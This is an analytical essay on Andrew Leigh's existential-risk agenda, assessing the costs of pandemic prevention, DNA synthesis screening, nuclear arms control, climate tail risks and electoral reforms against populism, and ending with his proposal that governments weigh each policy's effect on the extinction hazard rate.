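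The last estimate extrapolates from past terrorism and war. In the terrorism data, attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. By that rule, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people, and the estimate assumes that one in ten of those would end in extinction. Together with a similar calculation for war, this gives a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. If the rule holds, most of the expected deaths come from a few enormous attacks that a 50-year record probably wouldn't include, so a low death toll in that record is weak evidence of safety. However, the estimate relies on extending the rule from attacks that killed a handful of people to attacks that would kill billions.

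These low costs depend on counting future generations. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the survey's 2 per cent gives a cost of $1,300 per life-year, the research-based estimate gives $330,000 to $16 million, and the historical estimate gives $190,000 to $500,000. Rich countries often accept $100,000 per life-year for health care, so Leigh's claim that the case "remains substantial even after steep discounting of future benefits" is true only of the survey estimate.

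By the same method, the programme breaks even as ordinary health spending if the risk is about 1 in 4,000 per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than a hundred times higher, but the highest historical estimate, about 1 in 7,000, is below the break-even level. Leigh's case therefore holds without counting benefits to future generations only if experts are right that technology has made the past a poor guide to the risk.

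### Slowing dangerous capability

Leigh's first group of measures would make a pandemic weapon harder to build. He wants governments to screen DNA synthesis orders, secure research on dangerous pathogens, tighten laboratory practices and improve the tools for tracing an attack to its source. Screening means that companies making DNA to order check the customer and the sequence so that they don't supply anything dangerous. Yassif, Korol and Kane argue in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023) that restricting access is the best defence against terrorists and cults. Such groups may not fear punishment, but they usually lack a state's money and trained staff.

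Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that the main consortium of screening companies held about 80 per cent of the world market. Membership was voluntary, and companies that screened had to compete with rivals that saved money by skipping the checks.

The United States moved towards compulsory screening on 5 November 2026. A new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with a system that the government's standards agency has checked, and report suspicious requests. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

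The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (NTI, 2026) that the US policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Esvelt welcomed the policy but hoped suppliers would extend screening to all customers. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening necessary but only one tool among many, and asked for more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

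Congress could close the gap by passing a bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier selling to US customers (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, which FAI (2026) published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the US market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

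The White House issued a separate policy on laboratory research in July 2026. The director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, said it recognised "categories of research too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy goes further than Leigh, who asks for better security and practices but does not name any research that should stop.

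### Liability and a test-ban treaty

Esvelt's plan includes two measures that Leigh's lacks. One is legal liability for anyone who discloses a pandemic-capable agent, if the disclosure leads to a catastrophe of, say, ten million deaths, even when someone else misuses the information. Research institutions would have to insure against this liability. Insurers would estimate the danger and charge for it every year, giving laboratories a financial reason to avoid the riskiest projects.

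This is a standard economist's remedy for costs that fall on other people. Leigh describes the problem in those terms, so it is surprising that he doesn't propose this remedy. But no insurer could pay for a major pandemic, as Esvelt concedes. Esvelt would cap the cover at a large fraction of the insurer's assets, so premiums would still understate the harm.

Esvelt also wants a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against experiments that establish whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He argues that vaccine research doesn't need these experiments and that publishing the results would put a weapon within reach of thousands of people. The treaty would mainly have to restrain reputable scientists, since few would believe a rogue group's unverified claims.

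Researchers who look for dangerous viruses hope to prevent natural outbreaks. Esvelt calculates that their work would kill a hundred people for every one it saved if each virus they identified had a 1 per cent chance per year of being deliberately released. He calls 1 per cent conservative, but he infers it from a few people such as Aum Shinrikyo's virologist. At 0.01 per cent, the work would kill about as many people as it saved. A ban may still be wise, but the hundred-to-one ratio depends on his guess of 1 per cent.

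### Raising defences

The second group of measures would limit the damage once an outbreak had begun. Leigh lists surveillance for any pathogen, rapid diagnostics, wastewater monitoring, platform vaccines, stockpiles and health systems that can expand quickly. Surveillance for any pathogen reads all the genetic material in a sample to find whatever is spreading, while ordinary tests look for known diseases. A platform vaccine keeps the same basic design and changes only the part aimed at each disease, which saves development time. Stockpiles and spare hospital capacity help keep people alive while they wait for a vaccine.

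These measures also help against natural outbreaks, so a government can justify them without mentioning extinction. Some are cheap. Esvelt estimated that monitoring wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at airports might cost tens of millions. In the book, Leigh repeated the business professor Scott Galloway's suggestion that the United States swap the budgets of the Pentagon (about $700 billion) and its disease-control agency (about $7 billion), because disease kills more people than war.

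Vaccines may still come too late. Governments have aimed to produce one within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans in that time. He therefore prioritizes preventing infection, using comfortable, reliable respirators for workers who supply food, water, power and health care, and lighting that kills germs in shared indoor air. Leigh doesn't say what his "stockpiles" should contain, but they could include respirators.

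### Changing the incentives of states

Limiting access does little to stop a government that has its own scientists and laboratories. Like Yassif and colleagues, Leigh wants to deter states from developing or using biological weapons. They argue that deterrence works only if a state expects others to find out and punish it.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no inspection agency. When Yassif and colleagues wrote, its support unit had three full-time staff and the convention's budget was $1.5 million a year, compared with around $77 million in 2017 for the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged biological attacks but has never done so. Yassif and colleagues propose a permanent UN team to assess outbreaks of unknown origin, and more openness about national research. They admit that even intrusive inspections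 might not distinguish weapons work from legitimate science.

Punishment is even harder. Russia blocked the renewal of a UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, so Yassif and colleagues want penalties that no single state can veto. At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, but two years later somebody used the same type of agent against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Deterrence would require much harsher penalties than expulsions, and Leigh's phrase "credible international consequences" does not specify what they would be.

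### Australia's own rules

Australia has parts of Leigh's programme in place, but it relies on companies to screen DNA orders voluntarily. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Importing nucleic acid* explains that the risk of imported genetic material depends on what it codes for and how the importer will use it. The Gene Technology Act regulates work with genetically modified organisms rather than particular materials or people.

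In his Lowy Institute article, Leigh named one measure against bioterrorism, which was improving the security of DNA synthesis. In government papers released by the Department of Home Affairs, officials said that existing regulations give some protection for now but may need fine-tuning. In a paper dated January 2026, officials noted that established DNA companies had a good record of screening, but that falling costs had brought in new companies, and that the United States was encouraging its allies to consider screening frameworks.

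His government has done more on defence. The Australian Centre for Disease Control, which Labor had promised in opposition, became an independent agency on 1 January 2026. Leigh has complained that preparedness fades when attention moves elsewhere, and a permanent body for disease surveillance and pandemic planning could help prevent that.

### Nuclear weapons

Leigh's nuclear proposals aim first to make an accidental or panicked war less likely. One is a policy of no first use, under which a country promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. If its rivals believe the promise, they have less reason to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing their weapons. But nobody can verify the promise, and some US allies want the United States to keep the threat of first use to deter a conventional invasion.

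Leaders warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own, and the warning may be false. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, so that crews needed hours or days to prepare them, would allow time to discover the mistake. Critics reply that both sides might race to restore the alert in a crisis. Submarines reduce that problem, because a country whose submarines would survive an attack doesn't need to launch its land-based missiles at once. A recall system would let a government disable a missile in flight, but an enemy could try to imitate the signal.

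Smaller stockpiles would limit the damage if all this failed. Leigh's Lowy Institute article refers to "tens of thousands" of weapons pointed at cities, which is too high. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, with around 2,100 on high alert. In the long run, Leigh wants a "Manhattan Project II" to rid the world of nuclear weapons. The knowledge of how to build them would remain, but scientists could help by working out how inspectors can confirm that a warhead is real, and later that it has been dismantled, without learning its design.

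Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, thought Leigh was right to begin with no first use of nuclear weapons, lower alert levels and smaller stockpiles. In *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (Australian Book Review, 2022), his review of Leigh's book, he called Leigh's responses to the risks "hardly original" but worth repeating, because the public was disengaged and governments were slow. He judged the pandemic measures "unadventurous but right".

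Arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Australia has no nuclear weapons, and its influence is mostly diplomatic. In 2022 Leigh's government abstained in a UN vote on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which its predecessor had opposed.

### Climate change

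For climate change, Leigh proposes investing in renewable energy, limiting power-station emissions, and helping developing countries grow without the pollution that rich countries produced. He includes climate change among the extinction risks because of the worst cases, citing modelling that gave a 10 per cent chance of 6°C of warming.

In the lecture, Leigh cites the economist Martin Weitzman, whose 2009 "dismal theorem" explains why unlikely outcomes can dominate a decision. Suppose each extra degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does three times the damage. Each degree then adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman showed that something similar can happen when the probability of extreme warming falls slowly and people would give up almost anything to avoid ruin.

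The theorem depends on those assumptions. If there is a ceiling on the possible loss, or if the probability of warming falls quickly enough as the warming gets more extreme, the total is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which makes 6°C look less likely than when Leigh wrote. The case for his measures hardly depends on such extreme warming because, as he notes in the book, there are good economic reasons to cut emissions now even if the chance of extinction is zero.

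### Why asteroids were easier

Governments have already acted on one of the risks Leigh discusses, asteroid strikes. By 2011 NASA had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Leigh says in the lecture that better detection has reduced the risk. Detection can show that an asteroid will miss Earth, or give people time to deflect it.

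Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, so estimating the risk from asteroids takes much less guesswork than estimating the risk from AI or engineered pandemics. Nobody profits from asteroids or needs them for national defence. The deflection test cost about $325 million, which one country could afford without waiting for others, and if one country succeeds, everybody is protected.

Wastewater monitoring has some of the same advantages, since a country that pays for it gets earlier warning even if its neighbours do nothing. DNA screening is harder because a single careless supplier can undermine it. Disarmament is harder still because each nuclear power has to give up something it values.

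## Reforming elections and government decision-making

DNA screening, disarmament and limits on AI all need governments that cooperate and plan beyond the next election. In his 2021 book, Leigh argues that populism makes such governments rarer and proposes electoral reforms to weaken it. In the 2026 Giblin Lecture, he instead blames incentives and asks governments to change how they judge policies.

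### The argument against populism

Leigh defines populism as the idea that politics is a conflict between a pure mass of people and a vile elite. Populists can be on the left or the right, and the book counts Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among them as well as Donald Trump and Sarah Palin. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reducing long-term risks takes strong science, effective institutions, global engagement, and a sense of cooperation and order.
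2. Populists are "anti-intellectual, anti-institutional, anti-international and anti-irenic" (irenic means seeking peace and consensus), so they reject all four.
3. Curbing populism would therefore lower every long-term risk at once.

Gareth Evans, reviewing the book in Australian Book Review, thought Leigh went beyond Ord by linking extreme politics to extinction. Leigh's main examples of this link, in his Lowy Institute article, are Trump's withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord. Leigh adds that populists' scorn for experts made COVID-19 much worse, and that an international agreement on AI safety would probably be impossible with populists in charge. He also says the number of populist leaders in office has quintupled since 1990.

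The book gives five causes for this rise: jobs, snobs, race, pace and luck. Insecure and badly paid work makes people receptive to populists, and party elites fail to take the threat seriously. Racist rhetoric exploits fear of difference, and rapid technological and cultural change leaves people disoriented. Luck matters because some elections are close enough to have gone either way.

### Whether populists raise every risk

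Strong science and effective institutions are as useful for creating dangers as for controlling them. The Manhattan Project used both to build the atomic bomb. In the terms of Leigh's later model, they raise dangerous capability as well as defensive capacity.

The claim that populists reject all four is too sweeping. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to cut emissions faster than most of their rivals. Trump's first administration paid for a crash programme that helped produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. His second administration has gone further on DNA screening than Leigh's own government, which is not populist.

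Leigh's argument about global engagement is stronger. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. Trump left the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, much closer to the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. Because human survival is a global public good, a leader who abandons agreements can do damage that good domestic policy won't repair.

Leigh does not estimate how much existential risk would disappear along with populism. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises other existential risks, and he guessed that war between great powers accounts for about a tenth of the total risk, which he put at one in six. If populism accounted for as much, removing it would cut the total by about 1.7 percentage points, over eight times his combined estimate for nuclear war and climate change. Populism's share of the risk from AI, the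 largest risk, may be small, since companies and governments would still have reasons to race under moderate leaders.

### Lasting authoritarian rule

Leigh also thinks populism is dangerous because elected populists can become dictators. He describes how Adolf Hitler, Hugo Chávez and Ferdinand Marcos gained office through democratic processes and then dismantled them. He argues that elected leaders in Hungary and Turkey attacked institutions in steps often too small to notice.

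A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Ord discusses this possibility in *The Precipice* but does not estimate its probability separately. Leigh ranks it higher, and told Carroll that he would add "widespread authoritarianism enabled by surveillance technologies" to Ord's list. Dictatorships have usually ended through revolts, coups, lost wars or the death of a leader. Facial recognition and automated monitoring of messages could let a regime find its opponents before they organise, which would prevent some of these endings.

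One reviewer of the book replied that the regime would also have to be global, and populists tend to be nationalists. Many populist governments are also temporary. Brazilians voted out Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. In a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan thought the most likely route to it was a world government, because no free country would be left to show people a better life. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for another thousand. That is about 1 in 200 per century, or five times Ord's figure for nuclear war, so Leigh has reason to include the risk. But the Giblin Lecture describes a more direct route to totalitarianism than populism, in which one government or company gains AI far more advanced than everyone else's.

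### The reforms

Most of Leigh's electoral reforms are for the United States. The most radical, he told Carroll, is compulsory voting, which he would treat as a civic duty like jury service. Australia fines non-voters less than an hour's average wage, and he thinks this is enough to produce a high, representative turnout. Supporters of compulsory voting also expect it to weaken populists, since enraging a party's base to get it to vote gains little when everybody votes anyway. Weekend polling would make voting easier for people with weekday jobs. Independent redistricting would stop politicians from drawing safe seats, where candidates need to please only their own party's keenest voters.

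Under ranked-choice voting, people number the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody wins. The system hurts candidates who have passionate supporters but whom most other voters dislike. In 1998 Pauline Hanson, the leader of Australia's One Nation party, won 36 per cent of first preferences in the Queensland seat of Blair, against 25 per cent for Labor and 22 per cent for the Liberals. Hanson would have won under the American system, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Instead, the Liberal candidate won with 53 per cent after officials passed on the eliminated candidates' votes.

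Leigh would also reform the electoral college, which can give the US presidency to a candidate who loses the popular vote. Trump lost the popular vote by almost 3 million votes in 2016 but won it in 2024, so electing presidents by popular vote would have prevented only his first term.

Leigh wants export controls on surveillance technology, such as facial recognition, to make dictatorships less durable. China is a leading exporter of this technology, so controls by democracies alone would leave dictators with a supplier. His remaining measures are secure, well-paid jobs in places hit by technological change, an education system open to everyone, and a calmer style of politics based on the Stoic virtues of courage, prudence, justice and moderation.

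### What Australia and Brazil suggest

Australia has had weekend polling, compulsory voting, independent redistricting and ranked-choice voting for decades. Evans concedes that these measures may have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, but says it is hard to argue that they have produced competent, far-sighted government.

Even the protection against populism now looks weaker. One Nation, which political scientists usually class as right-wing populist, won 6.4 per cent of first preferences in the May 2025 election. By June 2026 it led national polls for the first time, according to Pearlman's *How far would Australia propel Pauline Hanson’s One Nation?* (2026). At the start of December, the eight-poll average in Sondagio's *Australian federal election polls* (2026) was 25.7 per cent for One Nation, 25.8 per cent for Labor and 24.1 per cent for the conservative Coalition.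 Pollsters disagree about One Nation's support, and Roy Morgan's *Federal Vote* (2026) put it at 21.5 per cent in late November.

About a quarter of Australians support a populist party, One Nation, despite compulsory voting. Ranked-choice voting may still limit its power. With three parties this close, One Nation could win many seats on a quarter of the vote if each seat went to the candidate with the most first-choice votes, but in Sondagio's average Labor leads it 52.9 to 47.1 after preferences. Roy Morgan's *One Nation takes the lead on primary* (2026) showed the same pattern in September, with One Nation first on 25.5 per cent but Labor ahead after preferences. This protection depends on other parties' voters ranking populists low. In Queensland's 1998 state election, when Coalition preferences flowed to One Nation, it won 11 of 89 seats.

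Brazil is a harder case for Leigh. It has compulsory voting, holds elections on Sundays, and chooses its president by popular vote, with a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Yet in 2018 Brazilians elected Bolsonaro, one of Leigh's own examples of a populist.

There is little direct research on whether compulsory voting hurts populists. The political scientist Anthony Fowler found that when Australian states adopted it, turnout rose by 24 percentage points and Labor's vote share by 7 to 10 points. Compulsory voting can change who wins by bringing in people who would otherwise stay at home. Whether that hurts populists depends on what those people think of them, and populists may appeal most to disaffected non-voters.

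### Whether the reforms match the diagnosis

The reviewer who doubted that populism leads to global dictatorship also complained that Leigh's reforms do not address the causes of populism. Populists win fair elections in strong democracies and then rewrite the rules. The reviewer found only one paragraph in the book that links its reforms to the five causes, and it covers only two of them. Leigh partly answers this in his Lowy Institute article, which lists jobs and education alongside democratic reform, and he told Carroll that the loss of good manufacturing jobs had fed populist anger. But jobs and education are broad aims that most politicians share, and he does not estimate how much pursuing them would reduce support for populists.

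In *Welcome to the Titanic*, the political scientist ’t Hart (2021) called the reforms sensible but "humdrum", and far too small for the dangers described in the rest of Leigh's book. His example of a proportionate answer is the Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror's plan for a global directorate of technocrats with the military power to enforce its decisions. It would come close to the unchallengeable world government that Caplan feared, whereas Leigh's reforms, though modest, don't create a new route to permanent dictatorship.

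Carroll said that if one American party backed compulsory voting, the other would oppose it. Leigh agreed that reform needs leaders who put the country ahead of their party. The reforms therefore depend on the kind of politics they are meant to produce, and Leigh said he sees fewer and fewer such leaders.

Leigh's call for Stoicism needs no legislation. He takes it to mean avoiding needless personal attacks and refusing to answer right-wing populism with a left-wing version, because heated arguments rarely help people who care about the long term. When Carroll asked how to make other people more Stoic, Leigh said he was not sure he had a good strategy.

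### Social media and political anger

By October 2026 Leigh had a different main explanation for angry politics. In his Melbourne speech *The Anger Machine*, Leigh (2026) argued that inflation, inequality and housing vary too much between countries to explain such a sudden global change. He thought social media, now people's main source of news, was the most likely cause because its algorithms choose posts that provoke a reaction. He said the Australian Federal Police receives around a thousand reports of threats against federal politicians a year. In Treasury Ministers' *Interview with Ross Solly, Canberra Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), he called social media "the biggest driver" of rising threats and violence.

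Leigh gave the speech two days after a vehicle struck Helen Haines, an independent member of parliament. Security chiefs had already warned about "online echo chambers", according to eNCA's *Threats of political violence soar in Australia's 'online echo chamber'* (2026). Leigh said early reports suggested a deliberate and political attack. Bornstein points out in *Big Tech* (2026) that the driver has since denied acting deliberately. Nobody has established a motive, so the incident is not evidence for Leigh's theory.

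Leigh's timing argument is stronger for recent anger than for the growth of populism. The Tony Blair Institute counted 4 populist leaders in power in 1990 and 20 in 2018, the same fivefold increase that Leigh cites. But Leigh says feeds of recommended videos from strangers spread after TikTok's launch in 2017, and most of that increase had already happened by then.

The government's Digital Duty of Care Bill would require platforms to offer a feed of posts from friends and family as an alternative to the algorithmic feed. Bornstein reports that Labor and the Greens have agreed to pass it with a right to sue technology companies for online harm. The choice of feed may have little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms,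 but their political polarisation did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and changing everyone's feed would also alter what people choose to post.

### Asking what a policy does to the hazard rate

The Giblin Lecture attributes the neglect of extinction risk to incentives, such as the temptation to let other countries pay, and gives populism almost no role. Calm, competent ministers face those incentives too. This explanation fits Evans's complaint about Australia better than the book's argument does, and it calls for changing how governments make decisions as well as whom voters elect.

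Leigh's main proposal is that governments consider how a policy affects the hazard rate when a technology could end the human species, just as they already consider effects on employment and growth, according to the Australian Treasury's text. He says a country that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made "a much less impressive bargain" than its national accounts suggest.

The lecture does not work through an example, but a hypothetical one shows how asking the question could affect a decision. In this example, a biotechnology programme would bring Australia A$1 billion more in benefits than it costs, but would add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of human extinction over its lifetime. At A$6 million per life, close to the figure Australian agencies use, the lives of 28 million Australians are worth A$168 trillion. The added risk therefore costs A$168 trillion ÷ 100,000, or A$1.68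 billion. Safeguards costing A$100 million would remove nine-tenths of that risk.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, ignoring extinction | A$1,000 million | A$900 million |
| Added chance of extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Cost of that chance | A$1,680 million | A$168 million |
| Net benefit, counting extinction | −A$680 million | A$732 million |

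When the appraisal includes the hazard, the programme is worth having only with the safeguards. A government using an ordinary appraisal, which leaves out the hazard, would approve the programme but reject the safeguards as a waste of A$100 million.

Leigh would call such safeguards "survival capital", by analogy with physical and human capital. The term covers institutions, monitoring systems, norms, backup systems and international arrangements that make collapse less likely. The comparison is useful because it treats protection as an asset to build up and maintain, whereas budgets usually record it as a cost. An accountant can value a bridge from what it cost or what drivers would pay to use it, but nobody has a comparable way to value a norm against dangerous research.

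The numbers in the table are also the method's weak point. Without safeguards, the programme passes only if it adds less than 1 in 168,000 to the risk, and no expert could tell whether it does. If Australia valued foreigners' lives as highly as its own citizens', the cost of the added risk would be almost 300 times larger and the programme would fail even with the safeguards. An official who wanted it approved could write that the risk was negligible. The question is therefore more useful for making departments look for cheap safeguards than for deciding which projects to approve.

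British officials already use a kind of hazard rate. The UK Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent includes about 1 percentage point for the chance that a catastrophe or upheaval will wipe out a project's benefits. But this allowance is the same for nearly every project, so it doesn't reflect whether a particular project raises or lowers the risk. Leigh's question would bring that effect into the assessment.

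He also wants governments to give prevention more weight, though he does not think every remote danger deserves an outsized response. He cites Jones's point that if it made sense to spend about 4 per cent of GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19, significant spending to prevent extinction is not fanciful. He does not name a new agency or law in the lecture to put this into practice.

### More specific proposals

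Other people have proposed institutional and legal reforms that Leigh leaves out. In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends that each major power appoint a senior official to track and respond to existential risks foreseeable in the next 20 years. He also suggests exploring ways to represent future generations in democratic institutions and to make it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of human extinction.

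Ord helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It proposed a chief risk officer for the UK government, a national institute for extreme risks, "red teams" to look for weaknesses in official plans, and a revision of the Treasury's discount rate. An independent risk officer could check a department's claim that a risk was negligible, which would close the main loophole in Leigh's test.

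The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The act requires federal agencies to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, repeat the assessment every decade, and plan how to protect civilians if a catastrophe happens, but it does not require anybody to reduce the likelihood of one. The research organisation RAND produced an assessment in 2024, covering AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising.

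Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to represent future people by advising these bodies and reviewing what they do. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't block their decisions. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage.

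In Australia, independent MP Sophie Scamps introduced a similar bill in February 2025 that would have created a commissioner and required the government to consider future generations. Parliament did not pass it before the election that May. The government could take a smaller step without legislation by adding Leigh's question to the seven standard ones that departments already answer about the impact of major proposals. In the Giblin Lecture, Leigh calls the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders", but he does not mention Scamps's bill or the Welsh law, or say whether governments should appoint somebody to represent future generations.
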